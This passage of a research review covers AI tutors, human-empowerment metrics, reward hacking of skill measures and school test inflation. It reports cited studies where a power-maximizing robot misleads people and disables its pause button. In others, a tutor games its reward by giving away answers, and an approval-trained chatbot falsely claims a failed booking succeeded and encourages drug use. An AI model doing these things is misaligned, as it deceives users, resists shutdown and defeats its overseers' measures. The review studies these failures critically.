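Nobody worked alone after using the assistants, so the study didn't measure the assistants' effect on skill. There is some reason to worry about beginners, because an assistant trained this way would write the code that a language model can easily predict, and that may be just what a new programmer needs to practice.

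### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, think power is about reaching goals, which channel capacity leaves out. They start with a wide set of possible goals, each of which is a condition that the world could be in. For each goal, a model calculates C, the chance that the person would reach it if they wanted to. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms and let C shrink if the goal takes longer to reach. With their preferred settings:

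**individual power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)**

Four goals that the person can certainly reach give 2 bits, as before. If the chance of reaching each one is 50%, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person has 0 bits. Because C is squared, two goals that the person can certainly reach count for more than four with a 50% chance each.

The assistant never guesses which goal the person has, but it needs a model of how they would behave with each one. In the 2025 version, people act partly out of habit and otherwise tend to choose better actions, with a parameter β setting how reliably they do so. If every option serves a different goal, the best number of options to offer is about e^β − 1, which is 6 when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. Maximizing channel capacity would always mean offering more options.

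The next step combines people:

**total power = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all people)**

The parameter ξ controls how much the total favors people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, their total is 0. If one of them then drops to 0 bits, the total becomes negative however much the other gains. An assistant therefore can't justify taking away one person's last either-or choice by giving more power to another person who already has such a choice. With ξ at 3, even gains for seven such people wouldn't be enough.

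Total power then has to be combined over time. In the simplest version:

**long-term power = −log₂ (expected sum of γᵗ × 2^(−η × total power at time t))**

Here γ is slightly below 1, so later moments count a little less. A larger η makes periods of low power count more heavily. The assistant favors actions that raise long-term power but doesn't always take the one with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham want this because their formula may miss some important aspect of power.

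The test of the 2025 version used a small grid, where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the space. Any open square could be the person's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce useful help. But the simulated person lacked only access, and the experiment included no skill they could gain or lose. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

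### Misled people and disabled buttons

Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to behave well in many ways, for example by asking for confirmation before doing something irreversible. They also name several side effects that most people would find alarming.

The robot might mislead people about each other. In one of the paper's examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is 33% and the other's is 100%. If neither does, both have a 17% chance. Each person should cooperate if they expect the other not to. The robot maximizes their total power by making each falsely believe that the other won't cooperate, so that both do. With accurate beliefs, they would settle on an outcome where one of them has only a 33% chance.

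The robot might also resist being switched off. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. In one numerical example, a person has 100 units of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is also a real chance that the person would destroy the robot, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects them to press it less than about one time in 11. It would therefore disable the button for people who are more likely to want a pause.

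The robot could also gain more power than it gives away. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening boxes of switches, some with labels only the robot can read. It hands over the switches the person can use and keeps the rest.

Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase human power overall, so it isn't clear that they are bad. This assumes the formula captures everything important about power. Someone with false beliefs about their neighbor has lost something, even if their chance of reaching their goal goes up. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalizing the robot, as a remedy, when people's beliefs about each other differ from what its model predicts.

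### People the assistant doesn't serve

An assistant that empowers one person can take power from others. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, which leaves colleagues with fewer choices. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps with what it was when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

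| What the assistant could do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on inferred goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

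The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so chance may account for part of the rates near 50%, but the contrast in the last row is much too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to stop them.

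These results are a partial defense of empowerment, because the usual alternative harmed bystanders more often when the assistant was powerful. Another response is to include bystanders in the objective, which Yang and colleagues tried by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached fewer of their own goals, and a company may not want to sell an assistant that does less for its customers.

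Heitzig and Potham's total already includes everyone and gives the most weight to the least powerful, but to use it, an assistant would need to model what every affected person can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders. The bystanders in their own study also never adapted, whereas real colleagues would complain or start booking rooms earlier.

### Whether the calculation replaces measurement

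The calculation requires a list of goals, but no exams, control groups or forecasts of anyone's wellbeing. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the result. If it has one goal for "own a car" but fifty for cars of different colors, a robot could raise the person's calculated power by offering more paint colors. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world. They also discuss giving more weight to goals the person is likely to have, which would require learning what people want.

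The model of the person is a bigger problem. If it overestimates β, people seem more powerful than they are, and the robot may offer them more choices than they can handle. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, which they call wishful thinking. The 2025 model is also partly unrealistic by design. To give the robot a reason to make commitments, it assumes that people expect the worst from the robot unless the robot has committed to something else. This may improve the robot's behavior, but it makes the calculated power less reliable as a measure of anyone's actual power.

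The calculation can also easily miss a loss of skill, because it includes the robot's help. Suppose a programmer has four goals and always reaches them with an assistant. After two years of relying on it, their chance of reaching each goal alone falls from 80% to 50%. Their power stays at 2 bits with the assistant running, but falls from 1.36 bits to 0 without it.

Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot account for people's dependence on it by including in its model a small chance at every step that the robot stops working. People who depend on it too much would then have less expected power. The model would need to predict how well people manage alone and how that changes as they delegate more. In the programmer example, the 80% and the 50% would have to come from testing people without the assistant.

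## Training an AI system on measured gains in skill

A developer could test people without the assistant and use their scores as a reward, so that training favors whatever leaves people more skilled. Few researchers have tried this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Fifteen trained the tutor specifically to teach, ten measured what people learned, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

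### Steering drivers toward situations they can learn from

One of the most direct attempts involves driving. In shared control, a car blends the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs with those of an expert controller. This makes driving safer, but learners may not be able to tell whether they or the controller got the car around a corner. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) changed the assistance so that it also takes learning into account.

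Their algorithm gives every situation, such as entering a tight turn at high speed, a score for how much a learner could gain from it:

**learnability = expected result with assistance − expected result without it**

The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. If a situation is easy, the driver does well either way, and if it is hopeless, the driver does badly either way, so both score low. The algorithm looks a short distance ahead, compares several possible paths, and steers toward the one with the highest total:

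**total = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward**

It also reduces the assistance in highly learnable situations, so that people can see the effects of their own actions.

Learnability is a prediction, and the algorithm never receives anyone's actual gain in skill. For the studies with people, Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability beforehand from other novices, including 17 who made 272 parking attempts, and kept it fixed. A high score doesn't guarantee learning, because if the controller is very good, the gap may be widest where a beginner is least able to cope alone.

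Sixty people, mostly university students, took part in two studies in a driving simulator. Thirty raced around a track and thirty practiced parallel parking. In each study, ten people practiced with the new algorithm, ten with ordinary shared control, and ten alone. Everyone drove without assistance before and after practicing.

On the track, lap times improved about five times as much with the new algorithm as with ordinary shared control. People who practiced alone improved their lap times even more, but they had about twice as many collisions while practicing, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than the algorithm group's did. In the parking study, the algorithm's advantage over ordinary shared control was more than sevenfold when people started from an angle they hadn't practiced, but the differences were weaker from the familiar angle.

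Real people drove better unaided after this kind of assistance than after the ordinary kind, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. A sevenfold ratio can mean that the ordinary group barely improved, and a study with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. The tests also came right after practice, so we don't know how long the gains lasted.

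### Using later answers as the reward

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and used people's later unaided answers as the reward. Their participants chose which of two sets of exercises would suit a fictional person, given that person's goals, health and preferences. On each question, the assistant could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request the recommendation. The reward was:

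**reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later, without AI**

Setting λ to 0 trains the assistant for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning.

The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions in the assisted part of the study and nine in tests without AI. During each block of practice, a person got the same kind of help on every question about a given concept, such as safety. If they then answered an unaided question about that concept correctly, the algorithm credited the help they had received on it. The algorithm had to estimate the value of four kinds of help in each of 64 situations, or 256 values in all. It had at most 852 test answers to learn from about skill gains, an average of about three per value.

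Buçinca and colleagues then tried the trained assistants on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, the assistant trained for accuracy beat one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. The assistant trained for learning had much less effect. In the smaller experiment, among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, those who used it scored higher on the unaided test than those who used the assistant trained for accuracy, but no higher than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, unaided scores did not differ significantly among the six assistants.

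The same data and algorithm therefore worked for an immediate reward and mostly failed for a delayed one. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the weak signal, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The assistant trained for accuracy had information about whether its own recommendation was wrong and could withhold it if so, which a real system usually can't do. It may also be that none of the four kinds of help teaches people much, in which case more data wouldn't have made the assistant better at teaching.

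Testing also takes time away from teaching. For the larger experiment, the researchers increased the test questions from 12 to 18 to measure learning more reliably, and cut the practice questions from 21 to 15 to make room. They suspect this left people with too little practice to learn from.

### How many learners one comparison takes

A standard formula shows why the signal is so thin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions of an assistant, at the 5% significance level, a simple trial needs:

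**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting an effect of 0.4 requires 98 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1, which is more realistic for a small change to an assistant that already works well, requires 1,568. If people also take a test beforehand and those scores correlate at 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the earlier scores roughly halves the number of people needed.

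Most studies are far too small to use for training an AI system on measured gains in skill. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 51 experiments with ChatGPT in education, in which the median group had about 36 students. A study with groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 standard deviations or more.

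Training doesn't need every comparison to be statistically significant, because an algorithm can average over many noisy ones. But a single learner's score contains very little information. If one of two tutors raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other, a student with the better tutor will outscore a student with the worse one only 52.8% of the time.

Ordinary training instead relies on comparisons of individual answers. If a rater picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, one judgment provides about as much information as 80 of these pairs of students. The judgment also takes minutes, while the students may need weeks of lessons before the test.

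Developers can also have models make the judgments. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor trained on 9,662 model-judged comparisons of replies. If each comparison had a 75% chance of being right, getting the same amount of information from test scores would take roughly 1.5 million students. The two kinds of information aren't interchangeable, since a reply judged better may not teach students more.

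### Which reply deserves the credit

Even a clear difference in test scores doesn't show which replies caused it. Suppose a student gets 1,000 replies from a tutor over a term, and together they raise the student's exam score by 0.1 standard deviations. The average reply contributes 0.0001 standard deviations. A trial that changed only one average reply would need about 1.6 billion people per group to detect its effect. A few explanations may produce most of the gain while hundreds of replies do nothing, but the developer can't tell from the exam score which replies helped.

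Researchers usually make this credit assignment problem easier by giving the algorithm fewer choices. Buçinca's assistant chose among four kinds of help instead of writing its own replies. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the conversation so far as a compact description of the student and trains the tutor to choose a general type of action based on it. A developer can then learn whether hints usually work better than worked examples for confused students, but not which hint to write.

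Another approach is to reward each reply for an immediate result, such as the student getting the next answer right. Adak and colleagues point out that frequent rewards are easier to learn from but easier to game. They add that delayed results are closer to real learning but noisier.

Ideally, a developer would try eight different replies on the same student at the same moment and see which one led to the most learning. A real student would remember the earlier replies, so this comparison needs a simulated student, which can be reset before each reply.

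### Tutors trained on simulated students

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) trained a small language model to tutor another model that played the student. The two had eight conversations about each mathematics problem, each up to 16 turns long. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and the share of correct answers was the main part of the tutor's reward. Other models judged whether the tutor was helpful and avoided giving away the answer. If any judge objected, the reward fell by a penalty, λ.

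The training algorithm compared each conversation's reward with those of the other seven and made every tutor reply in the conversations with higher rewards more likely. It did not identify which replies had affected the reward, which is tolerable when a conversation has only a few turns and the developer can run thousands of them.

The results on 500 new problems depended heavily on λ:

| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
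|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without the penalty, the tutor mostly told the student the answer. This earned a high reward because the test used the same problem, with the conversation still in view. With the penalty, the tutor gave away the answer less often, but the test still didn't measure learning. The model simulating the student never changes, so it can't get better at mathematics, and it was never tested on a different problem after the lesson. The published results come from simulated students and automatic judges, so they don't show whether a person would learn more from the trained tutor.

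Scarlatos and colleagues instead trained an AI tutor using a prediction as part of the reward. Their model estimates the chance that a student's next reply will be correct, and the reward combines this estimate with GPT-4o's rating of the tutor's teaching. Given one correct and one incorrect student reply, the model assigns the higher chance to the correct one 76% of the time. After training, the model's average estimate was 0.65 for the tutor's replies, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for human tutors'.

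The finished tutor's scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the model that produced them had also supplied the reward during training. That model had learned from conversations in which people played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real students is their most significant limitation.

### Learning to imitate real students

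*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make simulated students more realistic by training them on real people's records. It first trained a model on many learners' records in chess, English writing or mathematics, then adapted copies of it to 60 individuals. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 told to imitate the player.

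A simulator used for training must also respond to teaching as the real student would. The team tested this by giving each simulator a problem the student had gotten wrong, with some guidance, and checking whether it switched to the correct answer. The chess simulators did so 91% of the time. But the test compares the simulator's answer with the correct one, not with what the student did after the same guidance. A perfect score would mean the simulated student always understands, which no real student does. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so the real students had never seen it.

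The team then used a simulator as the reward for training a chess tutor. Experts rated this tutor more accurate and personalized than one trained on GPT-5.4's imitation of students. This suggests that better simulators can produce tutoring that looks better to experts, but their ratings can't establish that players improved.

Simulated students cost little to run, and a developer can replay the same moment with different replies. The developer can also run the same student with and without the tutor, which provides a perfect counterfactual. But their errors are systematic, so adding more simulated students doesn't correct them. If simulated students learn from long explanations that real ones would skip, training on a million more conversations will only push the tutor further toward long explanations.

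Adak and colleagues list several errors in simulating students. A model playing a confused student may already be able to solve the problem and reveal the answer too easily, or it may learn at an unrealistic speed. Teachers who reviewed simulated students found them unrealistically attentive. Most of these errors make the tutor look better than it is.

*To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in longer lessons, simulated students that choose one action at a time can drift away from the kind of student they are supposed to represent. Planning several actions together made them more consistent. But when only three real examples of each type of student were available, the simulations covered less of the variety in real behavior. The rarest behavior in such data often belongs to the students a tutor is most meant to help, so a tutor trained on these simulations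 may work worst for them.

### Adapting to real pupils

Two other teams tested trained systems with real pupils. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI tutor 20 sets of teaching instructions and trained a small model to choose one for each conversation, based on the subject and topic. The reward was a language model's score for 14 features of the conversation, such as whether the pupil showed understanding. They trained the small model on simulated pupils, then kept updating it during a trial with 359 Dutch high-school pupils on a tutoring company's online platform.

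In simulation, the system learned to favor having pupils explain the topic to the tutor, but with real pupils it switched to supportive, step-by-step coaching. The switch is an example of what simulation can get wrong, and of why even a little live data is valuable.

The trial provides little evidence about learning. Over the whole period, conversations with the adaptive tutor scored about the same as those with the company's existing tutor (0.565 and 0.569). Only about a fifth of conversations led to a practice exercise, so the rest produced no later result to learn from. In comparisons between conversations with the same pupil, exercise accuracy was 76% after high-scoring ones and 70% after low-scoring ones. With only 56 observations, that difference could easily be chance, so the trial was too small to show whether the reward tracks learning.

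The strongest evidence of unaided gains comes from the Taipei Python course. Chung and colleagues tested the 770 students on paper, without devices, and students given problems adapted by an algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the rest.

The exam score was not the reward, though. The algorithm estimated each student's skill, mainly from how many serious attempts they needed to solve a problem. A language model counted the attempts, ignoring changes such as fixing a typo. The algorithm then earned up to one point per problem:

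**reward = 1 − 0.25 × (levels between the chosen difficulty and the right one)**

The researchers set by hand which of four difficulty levels was right for a given skill, using a small pilot study and research on teaching. They also assumed that students learn faster from harder problems. The reward was therefore based on their theory of what helps students learn, and the exam tested whether optimizing for that theory worked.

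The adaptive system seems to have worked mostly by keeping students engaged. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group's advantage was associated with spending more time and making more attempts. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, although a rough calculation suggests that this difference could be due to chance. The overall result also needs to be replicated, because with about 385 students per group, a simple trial had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Trials with such low power tend to overestimate the effects they find.

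### Where measured gains can be the reward now

A developer can train directly on measured gains if the skill is narrow, people can improve at it within minutes or days, and the task includes a test. Driving in a simulator fits well because every lap without assistance produces a score, and beginners improve quickly enough for the gains to be measurable. Vocabulary, chess tactics and mental arithmetic have similar advantages.

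Suppose a language app randomly gives 10,000 learners one of two styles of hint, then starts the next day's lesson with a question about the same material, without hints. If 8,000 of them return, the app can reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points between the two groups on a question that half of the learners get right. The question must be a normal part of the lesson. If it were optional, as the exercises were for the Dutch pupils, the hints could affect both who answered it and how well they did. The developer would also have to check that neither style made people less likely to come back.

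One comparison a day gives 365 a year, enough to tune a few settings, such as when to offer a hint, how hard the next problem should be and how soon to review old material. Training a language model to write better explanations from scratch takes more comparisons than that, so the tutors that learned to write their own replies relied on simulated students or on other models' judgments.

Skills such as writing an essay or designing an experiment take much longer to develop, and people disagree more about how to score them. A developer can still train the system on a theory of how people learn these skills, as Chung and colleagues did for Python, and then compare how well people who learned with the old and new versions do on a test without AI help. If each comparison takes a five-month course, the developer can make about two a year.

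## What happens to a capability measure once it is optimized

A surrogate can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise it. Once a developer trains on a capability score, or keeps whichever design scores highest, the process also selects for errors that raise the score. How much the developer loses depends on what kinds of errors the measure makes, although people often treat Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as a flat rule that targets make bad measures.

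### How much of a high score is real

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as:

**M = G + ξ**

M is the measured gain, G is the true gain and ξ is the error. Optimization is represented by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. This doesn't specify how the developer reaches a high M, so it covers both training a system and picking the best of many designs.

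Suppose that true gains and errors are unrelated and both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same standard deviation. A design with a measured gain of 4 has a true gain of 2 on average, because the true gain and the error contribute equally to the total on average. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true gains, the average true gain is only a fifth of the measured gain, or 0.8.

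Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because raising the score still raises the true gain. But the score becomes less useful for telling good designs apart. With equal spreads, its correlation with the true gain is 0.71 across all designs but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4. The developer can trust that these designs are good on average, but the highest-scoring one may not be the best.

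The benefit can disappear if extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. As a simplified example, suppose one design in a thousand has a loophole, such as leaking the test questions, that adds anything from 0 to 20 to the measured gain regardless of the true gain. Everything else stays the same:

| Measured gain | Share of these designs with the loophole | Average true gain | Average true gain without loopholes |
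|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 59% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.0 | 4.0 |

A developer who picks the best of 100 designs will probably do well, because there is only about a 10% chance that any of them has the loophole. If the developer picks from 10,000 designs instead, the chosen one will almost certainly have the loophole and produce little or no true gain.

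In the weak version of Goodhart's law, the average true gain stays below some ceiling however high the score goes. This happens when true gains follow a bell curve and the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to them. In the strong version, the average true gain falls to its minimum as the score rises. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong version, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true gain is smallest. With one choice of settings, doubling the score threshold cuts the average true gain to about a quarter of what it was.

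Optimization can also do harm without heavy tails. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with twice the spread of the true gains, and the two have a correlation of −0.75. A measured gain of 4 then implies a true loss of 1 on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for bell curves excludes this case by assuming that true gains vary more than errors. The case could easily arise with an assistant that coaches people on likely test questions, because more time spent on coaching raises scores and reduces how much people learn.

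We don't know which of these cases describes tests of human ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

### What happened to school tests

Schools have faced this problem for decades. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will distort both the number and the activity it is meant to monitor. This warning, now known as Campbell's law, predicts that using test scores to make decisions will damage teaching as well as distort the scores.

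Texas students in the 1990s had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carried no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP.

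The state test also overstated how much the racial gap in reading had narrowed. Black and Hispanic fourth graders gained more than white students on the state test, but on NAEP, students of color and white students gained almost the same amount. Klein and colleagues cite research in which teachers at low-scoring schools reported more test preparation, which could explain why the two tests gave different results.

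Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth graders' NAEP scores in mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase. Another team at RAND, the research organization where Klein worked, had praised the state's NAEP results earlier in 2000. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as in direct conflict, but students can learn more mathematics while their state scores overstate the gain. The state test and NAEP also cover somewhat different material, so part of the gap between their results may reflect real learning that NAEP didn't test.

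Scores in Chicago also became inflated when they were tied to consequences. From 1996–97, pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and schools with too few pupils at the national norm in reading went on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that scores on this test rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Scores on a state test without these consequences did not rise comparably.

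In mathematics, pupils improved most on computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes. They improved little, if at all, on estimation, multi-step problems and interpreting data. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the exam, which suggests that they were trying harder for longer. Jacob reports that cheating increased but that it explains very little of the overall gain.

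Schools also changed who took the test and what they taught. They placed more pupils in special education or excluded them from testing, and held back more pupils in grades where the policy didn't require it. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, rose more slowly than scores in reading and mathematics. Jacob also describes a survey by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron that found Kentucky teachers shifted teaching time between mathematics and science to match the subject tested in each grade.

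*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz et al., 1991) describes one of the clearest examples of score inflation, from a large school district that replaced its test. Scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did much worse on it than pupils had when its results counted. The recovery therefore seems to have come largely from teachers getting to know the new test.

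Inflation is common but not inevitable. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, later found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. But the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests in Florida were closely correlated, for both score levels and gains. This is evidence that the high-stakes test ranked schools fairly, but it doesn't rule out inflation. If every school's gain were inflated by the same amount, the correlation would not change.

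The problem could be worse in AI training, because a training algorithm can try thousands of behaviors, with only the limits its developer builds in. Teachers can try only a few approaches a year, and professional standards limit what most of them will do for a higher score.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

The same kind of pressure has produced manipulation in simulated conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Before this experiment, the small models had already been through safety training, and they behaved well in most of the situations at the start.

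In one situation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

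In a more realistic version of the drugs example, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

An average skill score would also miss harm like this. If an assistant lowered the unaided skill of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Reading the conversations of 100 randomly chosen users could also miss the harm, since there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of the affected users.

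Williams and colleagues tested no real users and wrote the situations so that bad behavior would earn good ratings. The models are also old and small by today's standards. The results therefore show what training can produce when some people reward bad behavior, but not how often this happens in real products.

Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, more than 500,000 of them rated by users, is closer to real use. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially distorting conversations above-average ratings, but this didn't always hold when there were signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments in a way that conflicted with their values, because many of them expressed regret. But they were still above average when users had come to believe something false, probably because the users hadn't noticed.

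People therefore seem to give lower ratings when they recognize a harm during the conversation. A gradual loss of skill is easy to miss, so we should expect it to affect ratings more like a false belief than like a message the user regrets sending.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is better than the users' ratings might suggest, but the preference model wouldn't correct the problem either.

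A test of unaided skill is harder to influence than a rating, because flattery doesn't help a student solve an equation. A system trained on such a test would have to raise scores by other means than flattery.

### Five ways to inflate a capability score

Some of these ways have already appeared in schools or simulations, and others are inferences from how the scores work:

| How the system could raise the score | Has it happened? | Possible remedy |
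|---|---|---|
| Drill people on the tested material | Yes, in schools. A simulated tutor also gave away answers when its training didn't penalize this | Audit tests with different questions and formats |
| Steer people toward easier goals | Yes, in simulation, when the booking assistant talked users out of a trip | Choose the tasks before people use the system |
| Favor people who would improve anyway, or drive others away | Schools excluded weak pupils from tests. Inferred for AI | Test a random sample of everyone offered the system |
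| Make people do worse on the first test | Inferred | Compare final scores with a randomized control group |
| Make people rate themselves more highly | Inferred, although the Turkish students overrated their learning without any such training | Use unaided tests instead of self-ratings |

An assistant could lower people's scores on the first test by discouraging effort or by letting their skills fade beforehand. A control group solves this only if the developer assigns people at random before they use the assistant. That is harder with an existing product, because most potential participants will already have used it.

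### Audit tests and independent testers

An audit test measures the same skill as the main test but has no influence on training. NAEP was the audit test in Texas. It covers a lot of material because each student answers only a sample of the questions, and trained outsiders, rather than the students' own teachers, usually give it.

Texas also shows that changing the questions isn't enough. Each year the state published its test and wrote a new one, but the format and content stayed very similar, so teachers could still prepare students for it. An audit of an AI tutor should therefore test the same skill in different forms. If the main test has students solve equations, the audit could have them find the mistake in someone else's solution or set up an equation from a description. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while, but people may ask the tutor about them afterward, and those conversations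 could end up in its training data.

The audit can also become a target. A team that audits 50 versions of a tutor and releases the one with the best result has optimized for the audit, even if the training algorithm never used it. One precaution is to audit only the version the team plans to release and to use new questions each time.

Independent testers can stop a company from choosing a flattering outcome or leaving out bad results, but they can't stop its system from drilling people for the test. Texas scored the answers itself, and the gains still didn't carry over fully to NAEP. In Chicago, cheating explained very little of the rise in scores. Developers therefore need both independent testers and varied tests.

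### Testing a random sample later

If the developer randomly selects people to test from everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who stopped using it, the assistant can't influence who is selected. Testing people weeks later makes last-minute drilling less effective. But some of those selected won't take the test. Suppose 80% do, and those offered the assistant score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the control group. If the assistant lowered the ability of the missing 20% by 0.4 standard deviations, its average effect is zero. Developers should therefore pay people to take the test, and report how many in each group did.

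Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes roughly 1,570 people per group, so one comparison with a half-hour test takes nearly 1,600 hours of people's time. That is another reason to keep these tests for audits.

They also require the developer to know who its users are, contact them again and link their scores to the system they used. To keep such a program from becoming surveillance, Fan would let students opt out without academic penalty, delete data after a set time, and forbid using the results to make important decisions about individuals. Software that labels conversations may also misjudge the effort of people with disabilities or people working in a second language, so Fan would check its error rates for these groups.

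Privacy protections can make the measurement less accurate. If only 30% of users agree to take part, the sample represents only the kind of person who agrees. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what users did afterward. Developers should accept some of this loss of accuracy, especially at work and in school, where people may not be free to refuse and could lose a job or a place on a course because of a low score.

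### Several measures and a limit on optimization

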